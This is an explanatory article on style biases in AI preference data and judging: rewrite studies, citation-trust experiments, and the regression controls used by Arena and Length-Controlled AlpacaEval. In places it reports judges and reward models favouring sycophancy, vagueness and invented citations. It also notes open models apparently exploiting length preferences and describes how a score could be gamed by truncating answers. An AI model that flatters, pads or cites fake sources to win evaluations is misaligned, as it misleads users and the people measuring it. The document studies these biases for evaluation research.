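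Several of these rewrites changed more than style. GPT-4o had instructions to change nothing else when it altered length or structure, but not when it added jargon or vagueness. In the published jargon example, a remark that exercise helps with blood pressure and weight becomes a sentence about "adipocyte lipolysis", the breakdown of fat. The new sentence is harder to understand, but it also names a mechanism missing from the original.

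The short answer to the coat question ("£75. It goes up to £100, then loses a quarter.") can show where the line falls.

| Rewrite | New version | Change in substance |
|---|---|---|
| Technical synonyms | £75. The price appreciates to £100, then depreciates by a quarter. | None |
| Technical detail | £75. The two changes compound to a multiplier of 0.9375. | Adds a figure and drops the steps |
| Compliment | Great question! £75. It goes up to £100, then loses a quarter. | None |
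| Agreement with a user who expects £80 | You're right that it ends up about where it started. £75. | Softens the correction and drops the steps |
| Vagueness | The final price depends on how the two changes combine. | Removes the answer |
| Invented citation | £75 (Harlow, 2021). It goes up to £100, then loses a quarter. | Claims support from a source that doesn't exist |
| Real citation | The original answer with a link to the shop's price history | Adds evidence that a reader can check |

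Of these edits, only substituting synonyms and adding a compliment leave the content unchanged. A technical term can be more precise than the word it replaced, and a non-expert may not notice the difference, so someone who knows the field needs to check each claim in a jargon experiment.

The sycophancy rewrites had a similar problem. GPT-4o was instructed to validate the user's perspective and mirror their language. If a question calls modern art lazy, validating that view can change the answer's position as well as its tone. The judges' 75–85% may therefore reflect a liking for agreement as well as for compliments. An experimenter could separate the two by adding a compliment to an answer that still disagrees with the user.

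Vagueness is the clearest case of a change in substance. One rewriting instruction was to cover a wider range of topics without much detail about any of them, and the reverse was to go into more depth on the most relevant one. The evaluators were therefore choosing between breadth and depth, which is a choice about content, even though preferring breadth is often a mistake in answers to research questions.

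The published instruction for removing list structure is a copy of the one for removing flattery. This is probably a printing error, since GPT-4o did remove the lists and an instruction about flattery would not have led it to do so.

### Whether the training data explain the preferences

Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of these preferences in a sample of 2,500 training pairs from the Skywork data. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. A reward model could learn from this to treat lists, and perhaps technical terms, as signs of quality.

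The researchers then calculated how strongly each feature correlated with verdicts on the rewritten pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model, meaning that people slightly disfavoured the features while the model favoured them. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's, but this ignores the opposite signs.

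These correlations fit the idea that reward models exaggerate patterns in their training data, but they don't establish that the data caused the preferences. A training answer with more jargon may have won because it was also more accurate, and the study has no comparison model trained on data without the imbalances. The explanation also works poorly for length. Length had a similar correlation with the training labels and with people's choices on the rewritten pairs, where people usually preferred the shorter version. If longer answers didn't win more often in the training data, the models' preference for them must have another source, perhaps the language models they were built from.

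Changing the training data is a better test. Zhang and colleagues created a preference for bold text by adding a few hundred pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead tried to reduce existing preferences by adding each feature to rejected answers and training the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of the resulting pairs. The models then chose the vague version 29.8 percentage points less often, the one with jargon 25.8 points less often, and the longer one 15.2 points less often. The changes for structure and sycophancy were small enough to be due to chance. Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

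A modest amount of training data can largely remove a model's preference for vagueness, or teach it to penalize jargon. This doesn't establish where the preference for vagueness came from, because training can remove a preference it didn't create.

### Fake references and cheerful wording

Adding fake references to answers is a standard test of LLM judges. Guiming Chen and colleagues (2024) used it in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, an early comparison of human and model biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* includes a newer version in its benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, which covers 12 biases.

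The benchmark starts with pairs in which people preferred one answer. To test for authority bias, Gemini 2.0 Flash adds references to the worse answer and removes any from the better one. In the published example, the worse answer cites an invented book, *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy*, to support the claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. The sentiment test makes the worse answer more emotional and the better one less so. In its example, the wrong answer is "wonderful and exciting" and the right one begins with "Regrettably".

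The main measure is the Bias Sensitivity Rate, the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the rewrite. The table includes sycophancy for comparison with the previous study.

| Evaluator | Authority | Sentiment | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 28.2% | 22.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.9% | 12.3% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.9% | 10.6% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.6% | 6.7% | 9.2% |
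| o4-mini | 5.6% | 8.3% | 14.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1% | 5.5% | 8.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 6.6% | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6% | 4.7% | 13.7% |

Fake references rarely fooled the stronger evaluators. They fooled Claude in 3.1% of verdicts, or about 10 of 321. Claude was one of three judges that together chose flattering answers 75–85% of the time, but flattery reversed only 8.1% of its correct verdicts here. The two results are compatible because a small preference for flattery can decide close comparisons without making a clearly worse answer win.

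The rate also counts verdicts that changed through ordinary inconsistency, so the net change in accuracy is a better measure of how much harm the biases do. Across all 12 biases, Claude changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, and its accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points. GPT-3.5-Turbo changed 1,087 from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, and its accuracy fell by about 22 points.

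To stop length from distorting the results, the benchmark excludes pairs in which the worse answer is more than twice as long as the better one. But it applies this limit before the rewriting, and adding a reference makes the worse answer longer, so length may explain some of the authority effect. A variant that adds only length, like the one Zhao and colleagues made of their cited answers, would be a useful control.

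Gemini 2.5 Pro then discards any pair in which it no longer picks the better answer. This leaves 380 of 500 authority pairs and 397 of 500 sentiment pairs. Some of the discarded rewrites must have been faulty, but others may have had the most persuasive references. The filter therefore probably makes judges look more robust than they are, especially those that resemble Gemini.

Two human annotators checked 100 of the remaining pairs and found that 97% kept their original order of quality. The sample included only 12 authority pairs and 12 sentiment pairs. All 24 passed, but with so few pairs, the true failure rate for each type could still be as high as about 22%.

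Some authority tests change several things at once. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* has a model add fake citations and academic phrases such as "peer-reviewed consensus" to a wrong answer. The same procedure also makes the correct answer casual, hedged or unformatted. If a judge switches to the wrong answer, the cause could be the citations, the jargon or the changes to the correct answer.

### Whether people notice what a citation supports

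A reader can see that an answer has citations, but has to open the sources to find out whether they support it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, varied the number and relevance of citations separately in a randomised experiment with 303 people. Participants asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each person's answers came with zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant search results or random links from other people's questions.

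The software added the citations after the chatbot had written the answer, which isolated their effect unusually well. They appeared as numbers in square brackets, and people saw the address only when they moved the mouse over a number. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random, though less than when the links were relevant. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

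Participants checked the citations in only about 10% of the answers that had them. Random and relevant citations look the same until someone checks them, so the lower trust in random citations must come from the minority who checked, or from their greater caution afterwards. The published analysis of the number of citations treats about 3,000 ratings from 303 people as independent, so it overstates the precision of the result.

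Votes suggest a similar pattern. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on answers from models with web search. For roughly 800 conversations, they used a language model to label each cited page as supporting, irrelevant to or contradicting the claim next to it. They added the three counts to a Bradley–Terry model of the votes. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. One standard deviation more of either kind would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

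Miroyan and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of citations may influence users. That is plausible, but the analysis is correlational, and an answer with more citations may also be more thorough. The "irrelevant" category also includes pages loosely related to the claim, which a voter could reasonably find useful.

Experts may judge citations more carefully. *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, found that its users clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of its comparisons in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. An answer's chance of winning was 1.8 points higher with a one-standard-deviation increase in the diversity of its sources, but 3.5 points lower with the same increase in the number of citations.

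Hou and colleagues' result seems to contradict the *Search Arena* finding that users like more citations, but the two studies measure different things. *Search Arena* counts the sources an answer cites. Hou and colleagues count citations while holding the diversity of sources constant, so a higher count mostly means citing the same few sources repeatedly. Researchers could dislike this repetition and still want more sources.

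### How models respond to damaged citations

Hou and colleagues also edited the reference lists of answers from a smaller dataset, ResearchQA, without changing the answers themselves. Four LLM judges, none of which could open the sources, compared each answer that had an edited list with an unedited rival answer.

| Edit to the reference list | Drop in preference for the edited answer |
|---|---|
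| Future years, wrong past years or shuffled words in titles | 5.9 to 20.1 points |
| Web addresses swapped between references | 2.0 to 4.0 points |

The details of a reference therefore have some effect on the judges. But every judge penalised wrong past years more than future years, by 2.7 to 9.2 points. A judge assessing validity should do the opposite, because a publication date in the future is obviously impossible. One possible explanation is that a random past year makes a source look out of date, although the SciArena analysis found no significant preference for newer sources. Swapping the addresses had the smallest effect, even though it breaks every link a reader might follow.

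People and judges also differed on mismatched citations, which readers can spot without opening the sources. In some ResearchQA answers, a citation number in the text has no matching entry in the reference list, or a listed reference is never cited in the text. A one-standard-deviation increase in these mismatches was associated with a 10.1-point lower chance of winning among human experts. The judges showed no comparable penalty, but the dataset has only 169 comparisons, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

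Citations can also make a model less likely to accept a claim. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) crossed true and false claims with real and fabricated citations, and added a condition without citations. They recorded whether each of seven models gave a wrong reply, so the study measures acceptance of a claim rather than preference between answers.

Fabricated citations increased errors on true claims in all seven models, by 3 to 22 percentage points. The pressure of authority, which Khurana and colleagues give as the cause, doesn't explain this increase well. The citations supported the true claims, so a model that deferred to them should have made fewer errors. In Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini, fabricated citations also reduced errors on false claims, so these three models seem to have raised their threshold for accepting any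 claim with a citation. Gemma and Phi-4 models made more errors on both true and false claims.

Some of the errors on true claims may come from the scoring. Another language model, Qwen3-8B, labelled the replies and couldn't check whether a source existed. If a reply confirmed the claim but disputed the fake source, Qwen3-8B might have counted it as a denial. But real citations also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models, so fake sources can't fully explain the errors.

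The position of the citation mattered more than the prestige of the journal. Opening with "According to [source]" was one of the two most harmful formats for five of the seven models, while giving only an author and year was the least harmful for six. Citing an invented article from an elite journal had about the same effect as citing one from an obscure journal.

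## Removing style from existing preference data by regression

Rewriting can't help with votes already cast, because each voter saw only the original answers. Arena's style control instead adjusts those votes by regression. Length-controlled AlpacaEval does something similar with an LLM judge's verdicts.

### The regression behind style control

In the method Li and colleagues describe, the data have one row per vote and one column per model on the leaderboard. Each row has 1 in the column for the model on the left, −1 in the column for the model on the right and 0 in the others. The outcome is 1 if the left model wins and 0 if it loses. A logistic regression on these columns alone gives the ordinary ranking, with one strength β per model.

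Style control adds a column for each style feature, containing the difference between the two answers. The first version had four features: length in tokens, and the numbers of Markdown headers, list elements and bold phrases. If *z* is the difference on one feature and γ is its coefficient, the chance that model A beats model B is:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

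The regression estimates every β and γ together, choosing the values that make the recorded votes most probable. Estimating the strengths first and the style coefficients afterwards would not work, because a wordy model's strength would already include any advantage from its longer responses.

The style coefficients come mostly from variation within pairs of models. If model A usually writes longer answers than model B, the model columns account for A's usual win rate. The length coefficient then depends on whether A wins more often when its answer is longer than B's by more than usual.

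The gap β_A − β_B is the log-odds that model A beats model B when their answers match on every recorded style feature. The coefficient γ for a style feature is the change in those log-odds when the difference in that feature grows by one unit, whichever models wrote the answers.

### Measuring a difference in length

Li and colleagues measure length differences in proportion to the total length of the two answers. If ℓ is an answer's length in tokens, they calculate this ratio and then normalize it:

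$$\frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B}$$

Before normalizing, answers of 500 and 520 tokens give −20/1,020, or about −0.02. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens give −20/60, or about −0.33. The answers in each pair differ by 20 tokens. A reader would hardly notice this difference in the first pair, but in the second, one answer is twice as long as the other.

Normalizing puts all the features on a common scale so that their coefficients are comparable. Li and colleagues don't give the formula, but they probably divide by the standard deviation. In the example below, which omits this step, A is the stronger model, with a lead of 0.3, and the length coefficient is 1.2. Both numbers are invented.

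| A's length | B's length | Length term | A's predicted win rate | A's predicted win rate without the length term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 520 | 1.2 × (−0.02) = −0.02 | 56.9% | 57.4% |
| 20 | 40 | 1.2 × (−0.33) = −0.40 | 47.5% | 57.4% |

In the second pair, the regression predicts that voters will slightly prefer B, but that they would prefer A if the lengths matched. The style-controlled leaderboard ranks by strength alone, so it places A above B.

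Without a length column in the regression, each model's estimated strength would include the usual effect of its response length. If A's length ratio averages −0.2 against its opponents, its estimated strength would be about 0.24 lower than its length-adjusted strength, or about 42 points lower on the Elo scale.

The same ratio measures formatting more crudely. One bold phrase against none gives 1, and so do twenty. If neither answer has bold text, the ratio is 0/0, and the analyst has to set it to zero.

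### What the 2024 votes showed

The original version of LMSYS's post *Does style matter?* (August 2024) includes the coefficients from three regressions. LMSYS is the research group that started Chatbot Arena.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
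| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249. If one unit is one standard deviation, a one-unit increase in length raises an even chance of winning to about 56%, while the same increase in lists raises it to less than 51%. Lists look more important when the regression leaves out length, because long answers tend to contain more lists. Bold has the smallest coefficient in the full regression, although it had the largest effect when Zhang and colleagues removed one formatting element at a time.

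The ranks changed more than the small formatting coefficients might suggest. Models can share a rank if the votes don't clearly separate them.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both | Hard prompts: no control → both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 → 3 |
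| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 → 7 |

GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, and the two Claude models rose. Llama 3.1 405B kept the same overall rank and gained only one place on hard prompts, although LMSYS also describes it as rising substantially.

A model's adjustment depends on its style as well as on the coefficients. Claude 3 Opus gained two places from the length control and eight from the formatting control, probably because it used much less Markdown than its rivals. Grok-2 mini lost nine places with either control alone but only twelve with both, because its long answers were largely also its formatted ones.

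### Adding tone and emojis

In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the regression to emojis and tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. They counted the emojis in each model's answers and had Gemini 2.0 Flash label the tone, from "very negative" to "very positive". They told Gemini to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the topic, and to judge only how the chatbot expressed itself.

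| Feature | Full regression | Emojis and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold | 0.0135 | – |
| Emojis | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

Chen and colleagues had suspected that tone and emojis might influence votes as much as layout does. That seems about right for tone, whose coefficients are similar in size to those for formatting, but the coefficient for emojis is close to zero. Length matters far more than anything else in the table. The advantage of a positive tone shrinks when the regression includes length and formatting, which suggests that cheerful answers tend to be longer or more heavily formatted.

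Every answer has exactly one tone, so the five tone differences in a vote always add up to zero, and only the gaps between the tone coefficients are meaningful. The negative coefficient for neutral answers means only that they did worse than positive ones. If the regression measures tone in standard deviations, a rare tone can also have a tiny coefficient even if it has a large effect on the few votes where it appears. That may be why the coefficient for a very negative tone is so small.

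Chen and colleagues also report win rates by tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which they attribute to requests such as "Roast me". These percentages don't adjust for length or for which model wrote the answer, so the true effect of tone is probably smaller.

With the extra features, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, and Claude 3.7 rose.

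### How Arena uses style control now

Style control was optional at first. A leaderboard snapshot from early 2025 on Hugging Face lists the style-controlled rank in a second column, with a preview of Grok-3 third instead of first. By October 2026, style control was the default view of the text leaderboard, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a third-party tracker.

The default varies by task. In August 2025, Arena switched its leaderboard for models with web search back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. Applying style coefficients from one setting to another could therefore make a ranking worse.

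Since July 2025, Arena's wider calculation has also given less weight to votes on pairings that appear often, so that popular models don't dominate the result. This change widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties.

It is less clear whether the current adjustment includes tone. Chen and colleagues planned to add sentiment control to every category. But LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which accompanied the release of about 140,000 conversations from 2025, mentions only token and Markdown counts as the data for style control. It also describes the style coefficients as fairly stable over time. Researchers can test other features on the votes in this release with Arena-Rank, the ranking software Arena has released.

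### Other leaderboards and other features

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) applies the same method to votes from the company's own chat application, where users compare an answer from their current model with one from another model. The regression adjusts for differences in token count, number of Markdown elements and loading time, and for whether a model was already part of the conversation.

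Scale uses the plain difference in tokens, so it treats a pair of answers with 500 and 520 tokens the same as a pair with 20 and 40. That seems a poor choice for short answers, though it may matter little when most of the variation is between long ones. Large differences in length did matter, since the left-hand answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer.

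With all three adjustments, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes long answers, fell from first place to fourth, and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. Adjusting for Markdown alone moved OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth, because o3 often returned plain text.

Surprisingly, the coefficient for loading time showed that slower answers won more often. Scale AI suggests that users may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. But a model that spends longer reasoning may also give a better answer, in which case adjusting for loading time removes some of the real difference in quality. Adjusting for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh.

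The model columns matter as much as the choice of style features. *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction* (Chevi, Inui and colleagues, 2025) regressed three existing sets of votes on nine style features, without columns for the models. In the two sets from Chatbot Arena, richer information went with 68% and 89% higher odds of winning. In the third set, MultiPref, richness had no significant association with winning, and complex vocabulary had the strongest association (46%).

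Chevi and colleagues compared only answers with similar meanings, which removes some differences in substance. But if better models also write richer answers, the coefficient for richness includes some of the effect of those models' other strengths. Richness of information is also arguably part of substance.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark with 805 instructions. A model answers each one, and an LLM judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the answer with one from a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. The judge gives the probability that the model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate.

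Developers could raise this win rate simply by making their models write more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore estimate what it would have been if the model's answers had been as long as the baseline's. Their regression has three terms:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\varphi_m \tanh\big(\tfrac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,d_x}_{\text{question}}\Big)$$

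The first term is the difference in strength between model *m* and baseline *b*. In the second, ℓ is the length of an answer, *s* is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ is the model's own length coefficient. In the third, *d* measures how hard question *x* is for the baseline, and the ψ terms allow difficulty to affect each model differently.

The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's gets a value of 0.76, and one that is two standard deviations longer gets 0.96. The first standard deviation of extra length therefore counts for much more than the second, and any length beyond that adds almost nothing.

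To obtain the adjusted score, Dubois and colleagues set the length difference to zero, which removes the second term, and average the predictions over all the questions:

$$\text{adjusted win rate} = 100 \times \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,d_x\big)\Big]$$

Suppose a model has a strength term of −0.4 and a length coefficient of 1, and its answer to a question of neutral difficulty (*d* = 0) is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The regression predicts a win rate of σ(−0.4 + 0.76), or 59%. Without the length term, the prediction is σ(−0.4), or 40%.

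A joint regression on all the models first estimates the difficulty of each question. A separate regression for each model then uses those difficulties to estimate that model's three coefficients. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change the scores of the others. As with an ordinary win rate, the baseline scores exactly 50% against itself, and swapping the model and the baseline turns a score of 30% into 70%.

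If each model has its own length coefficient, a developer could inflate a model's score by cutting most of its bad answers down to a few characters, so that the regression attributes their failure to length. Doing this to answers from GPT-4 raised its score from 3.7% to 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty on large length coefficients, but the score still rose to 12.2%.

### Results on AlpacaEval

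Dubois and colleagues tested the adjustment by asking models to be as concise or as detailed as possible. A score unaffected by length would change little between the two instructions, provided the content stayed much the same.

| Model | Original, concise | Original, detailed | Adjusted, concise | Adjusted, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
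| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 12.8% | 15.8% | 22.0% |

GPT-4 Turbo's range shrank from 41 percentage points to 10, and Mixtral's almost disappeared. Claude 2.1's range fell only from 15 points to 12, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew slightly, although both shrank relative to the scores. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, because the concise answers may leave out something useful.

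The adjustment mostly helped proprietary models, whose answers tended to be shorter. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places, while several open models trained on preference data fell eight. Dubois and colleagues say this is consistent with open models having exploited the judge's preference for length.

The adjusted ranking's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's also rose, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the evidence for an improvement is not conclusive (*p* = 0.07). The Arena ranking in this comparison had no style control, so it still included whatever advantage long answers had with human voters. Removing the effect of length from the judge's verdicts may have improved the match because the judge favored long answers more than people did.

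Two simpler corrections did less well. One averages two win rates, one for questions where the model wrote more than the baseline and one for questions where it wrote less (0.95). The other divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference (0.96).

### How the two adjustments differ

| | Arena style control | Length-controlled AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | Human votes between many pairs of models | An LLM judge's comparisons with one baseline |
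| Style features in the first version | Length, headers, lists, bold | Length |
| Length coefficient | One for all models | One for each model |
| Length difference | Relative to the total length | In standard deviations, with diminishing returns |
| Question difficulty | No term | One value per question, with a separate slope for each model |
| Adjusted score | Relative strength when recorded styles match | Win rate if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's |

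A shared length coefficient is estimated from every vote, so it is precise, and no single model can change it much. But it assumes that extra length has the same effect on votes for every model. If one model uses the space for helpful examples and another for repetition, the shared coefficient will be too low for the first and too high for the second. Separate coefficients allow for this difference, but each is estimated from only 805 comparisons. They also lower the score of the model with the helpful examples more, because its extra length wins it more comparisons.

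AlpacaEval can estimate the difficulty of each question because every model answers the same questions. Arena's users write their own prompts, so most prompts have too few votes to estimate their difficulty. When a voter compares two models, difficulty that affects both equally cancels out. If it affects one model more, Arena can show this only by ranking the models separately on a category such as hard prompts.

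Li and colleagues call length a confounder, though they acknowledge that the label is partly a matter of interpretation. Dubois and colleagues call it a mediator, which fits a ranking of models better. The arithmetic is nearly the same, and both adjusted scores leave out the part of a model's success that the regression attributes to length.

An adjusted AlpacaEval score always refers to the baseline's length, while an Arena strength is not tied to a fixed length. For a model that writes much less than the baseline, the adjusted score is therefore a prediction about answers the model rarely gives. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 had an average length of 1,140, compared with 2,049 for the baseline. The adjustment nearly doubled its win rate, from 15.8% to 30.2%, and the size of that correction depends heavily on the assumed shape of the length curve.

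## Finding out when a regression control is wrong

Small errors in a length adjustment matter most when the methods being compared have similar scores. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) proposes a way to control the length of a model's answers during training. On one set of hard prompts, adjusting for length cut the method's score from 20.40 to 17.30, leaving it 0.37 points ahead of its nearest competitor. The adjustment was about eight times as large as that lead, so a modest error that affected one method more than the other could reverse their order.

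### Unmeasured differences in quality

Suppose that the log-odds of model A beating model B in a given vote are:

$$\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z + \delta q$$

Here *z* is the difference in length, and *q* is the difference in correctness, which is 1 if only A's answer is right, −1 if only B's is right and 0 otherwise. If nobody has recorded *q*, the length coefficient absorbs part of its effect:

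$$\tilde{\gamma} \approx \gamma + \delta\pi$$

π is the average increase in *q* for each extra unit of *z*, comparing answers from the same pair of models. Statisticians call the extra term omitted-variable bias. If correctness is worth 1.0 on the log-odds scale and one unit of length predicts 0.3 of correctness, the length coefficient absorbs 0.3 that belongs to substance. With a true length effect of 0.1, the regression reports about 0.4. The formula is exact for linear regression but only approximate for logistic regression, where leaving out a variable also tends to pull the other coefficients towards zero.

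The error also affects the ranking. If a model's answers are half a unit longer than its rivals', the regression deducts 0.20 from its log-odds instead of 0.05. The excess lowers the model's rating by about 26 Elo points. If longer answers are more often wrong, π is negative and the regression understates the effect of length.

If the length coefficient falls when the analyst adds a measure of substance, that is a sign the control is wrong. Few votes come with such a measure, but the analyst can mark the answers to a sample of maths or coding questions and add correctness to the regression. In the example, the length coefficient would drop from about 0.4 to 0.1. The analyst can also discard some of the marked votes to change the correlation between length and correctness, as Reber and colleagues did with film reviews. If the length coefficient changes with that correlation, it still reflects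 correctness.

Even without any marks, we can estimate how strong the hidden link, π, would have to be to explain all of Arena's length coefficient, which was 0.249 in 2024. If correctness is worth 1.0, π would have to be about 0.25. That seems high for correctness alone, but longer answers may also be more complete.

### Models that never write short answers

In an appendix to *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) object that AlpacaEval doesn't check whether a model's response lengths overlap with the baseline's. If the model always writes more than the baseline, there are no comparisons at equal length to support its adjusted score.

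They suspected this problem in one of their own results. After they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to imitate a stronger model's answers, its responses were 1,883 characters longer on average. Its length-controlled score seemed too high to them because its score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark with known answers, had risen only from 41.5% to 43.9%. They suggested lack of overlap as an explanation but didn't test it.

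Such a score can be fragile. In an invented example, half of a model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the other half are two standard deviations longer. The table uses AlpacaEval's length curve but leaves out question difficulty and the penalty on large coefficients.

| Win rate, one standard deviation longer | Win rate, two standard deviations longer | Length coefficient | Adjusted win rate |
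|---|---|---|---|
| 59.9% | 59.9% | 0 | 59.9% |
| 59.9% | 62.2% | 0.49 | 50.6% |

A change of 2.3 points in one group lowers the adjusted score by 9 points, and with about 400 answers in each group, chance alone could easily produce a 2.3-point change. The adjusted score is this sensitive because the curve is nearly flat between one and two standard deviations, so the regression estimates a steep stretch near zero from a tiny difference further out.

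The check is to count how many of each model's answers are close to the baseline's length. If few are, the model's score should be marked as an extrapolation. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest prompting these models for shorter or longer answers. This supplies the missing answers near the baseline's length, but an instruction to be brief may also change the content.

Arena uses the same length coefficient for every model, so a model that never writes short answers gets its adjustment from votes on other models. Its score may look precise even though there are no votes on short answers from that model to check whether they would do as well as the regression assumes.

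### Removing quality along with length

Worked reasoning makes an answer longer and can also make it better. Suppose showing its reasoning raises a model's log-odds of winning by 0.5, with 0.4 due to fewer mistakes and 0.1 due to voters' preference for long answers. An adjustment for length that is meant to remove the 0.1 may also remove much of the 0.4, which is called over-adjustment.

If length is a confounder, as Li and colleagues call it, the raw score is a biased estimate of a model's "intrinsic ability" and the adjusted score improves on it. If length is instead a mediator, as Dubois and colleagues call it, the raw win rate correctly measures how often the judge prefers a model, and the adjusted rate measures something else.

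The second view suits a leaderboard better. Length can confound a comparison of models only if it influences which model answers a question, and it can't when an arena picks the models at random, as Compar:IA did for 72% of the votes analysed by Zilinskas and colleagues. The raw ranking from those votes therefore already measures which models Compar:IA's voters prefer. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which describes the Arena-Hard benchmark, mixes the two views. It calls style a potential confounder but says the adjustment answers the question "What would the preference be if everyone has the same style?"

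Researchers who treat length as a mediator still need to measure quality. The estimate at equal length is wrong if something unrecorded, such as worked reasoning, affects both the length of an answer and the verdict on it.

If an adjustment removed only bias, the new ranking should usually agree better with tests of capability that don't rely on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues looked for this improvement in the French rankings and didn't find it. Across 38 models, the ranking's correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of capability, fell from 0.717 to 0.703 after adjusting for formatting, and to 0.635 after also adjusting for length and language. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks they used, but every confidence interval for the change included zero.

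So the data don't show that the adjustment made the ranking a better or worse measure of capability. They also omit some of the largest changes in rank. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th, but the comparison with the Epoch index included neither model.

### Correlated features and the wrong curve

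When two features usually occur together, few votes help separate their effects. A coefficient may then change a lot when the analyst adds a related feature, or make little sense beside the others. The French regression includes two measures of vocabulary variety. One is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and the other is the same ratio within a moving window of 50 tokens. The odds of winning were 26.3% lower with a one-standard-deviation increase in the first measure and 16.8% higher with a one-standard-deviation increase in the second.

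The first ratio falls automatically as a text gets longer, so its coefficient partly reflects length. This probably explains why voters appear to both dislike and like variety. It also makes the length coefficient in the same regression (8.3% higher odds) hard to interpret.

Style features can also be correlated with which model wrote the response. In a regression without columns for the models, longer sentences went with 23.7% higher odds of winning. Adding those columns reduced the figure to 2.3%, which was no longer significant. Models that write long sentences tended to win, but sentence length probably contributed little to their wins.

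The analyst can check for these problems by removing one feature at a time and refitting the regression on the same votes. If the individual coefficients change but the group's combined effect stays steady, only the combined effect is worth reporting.

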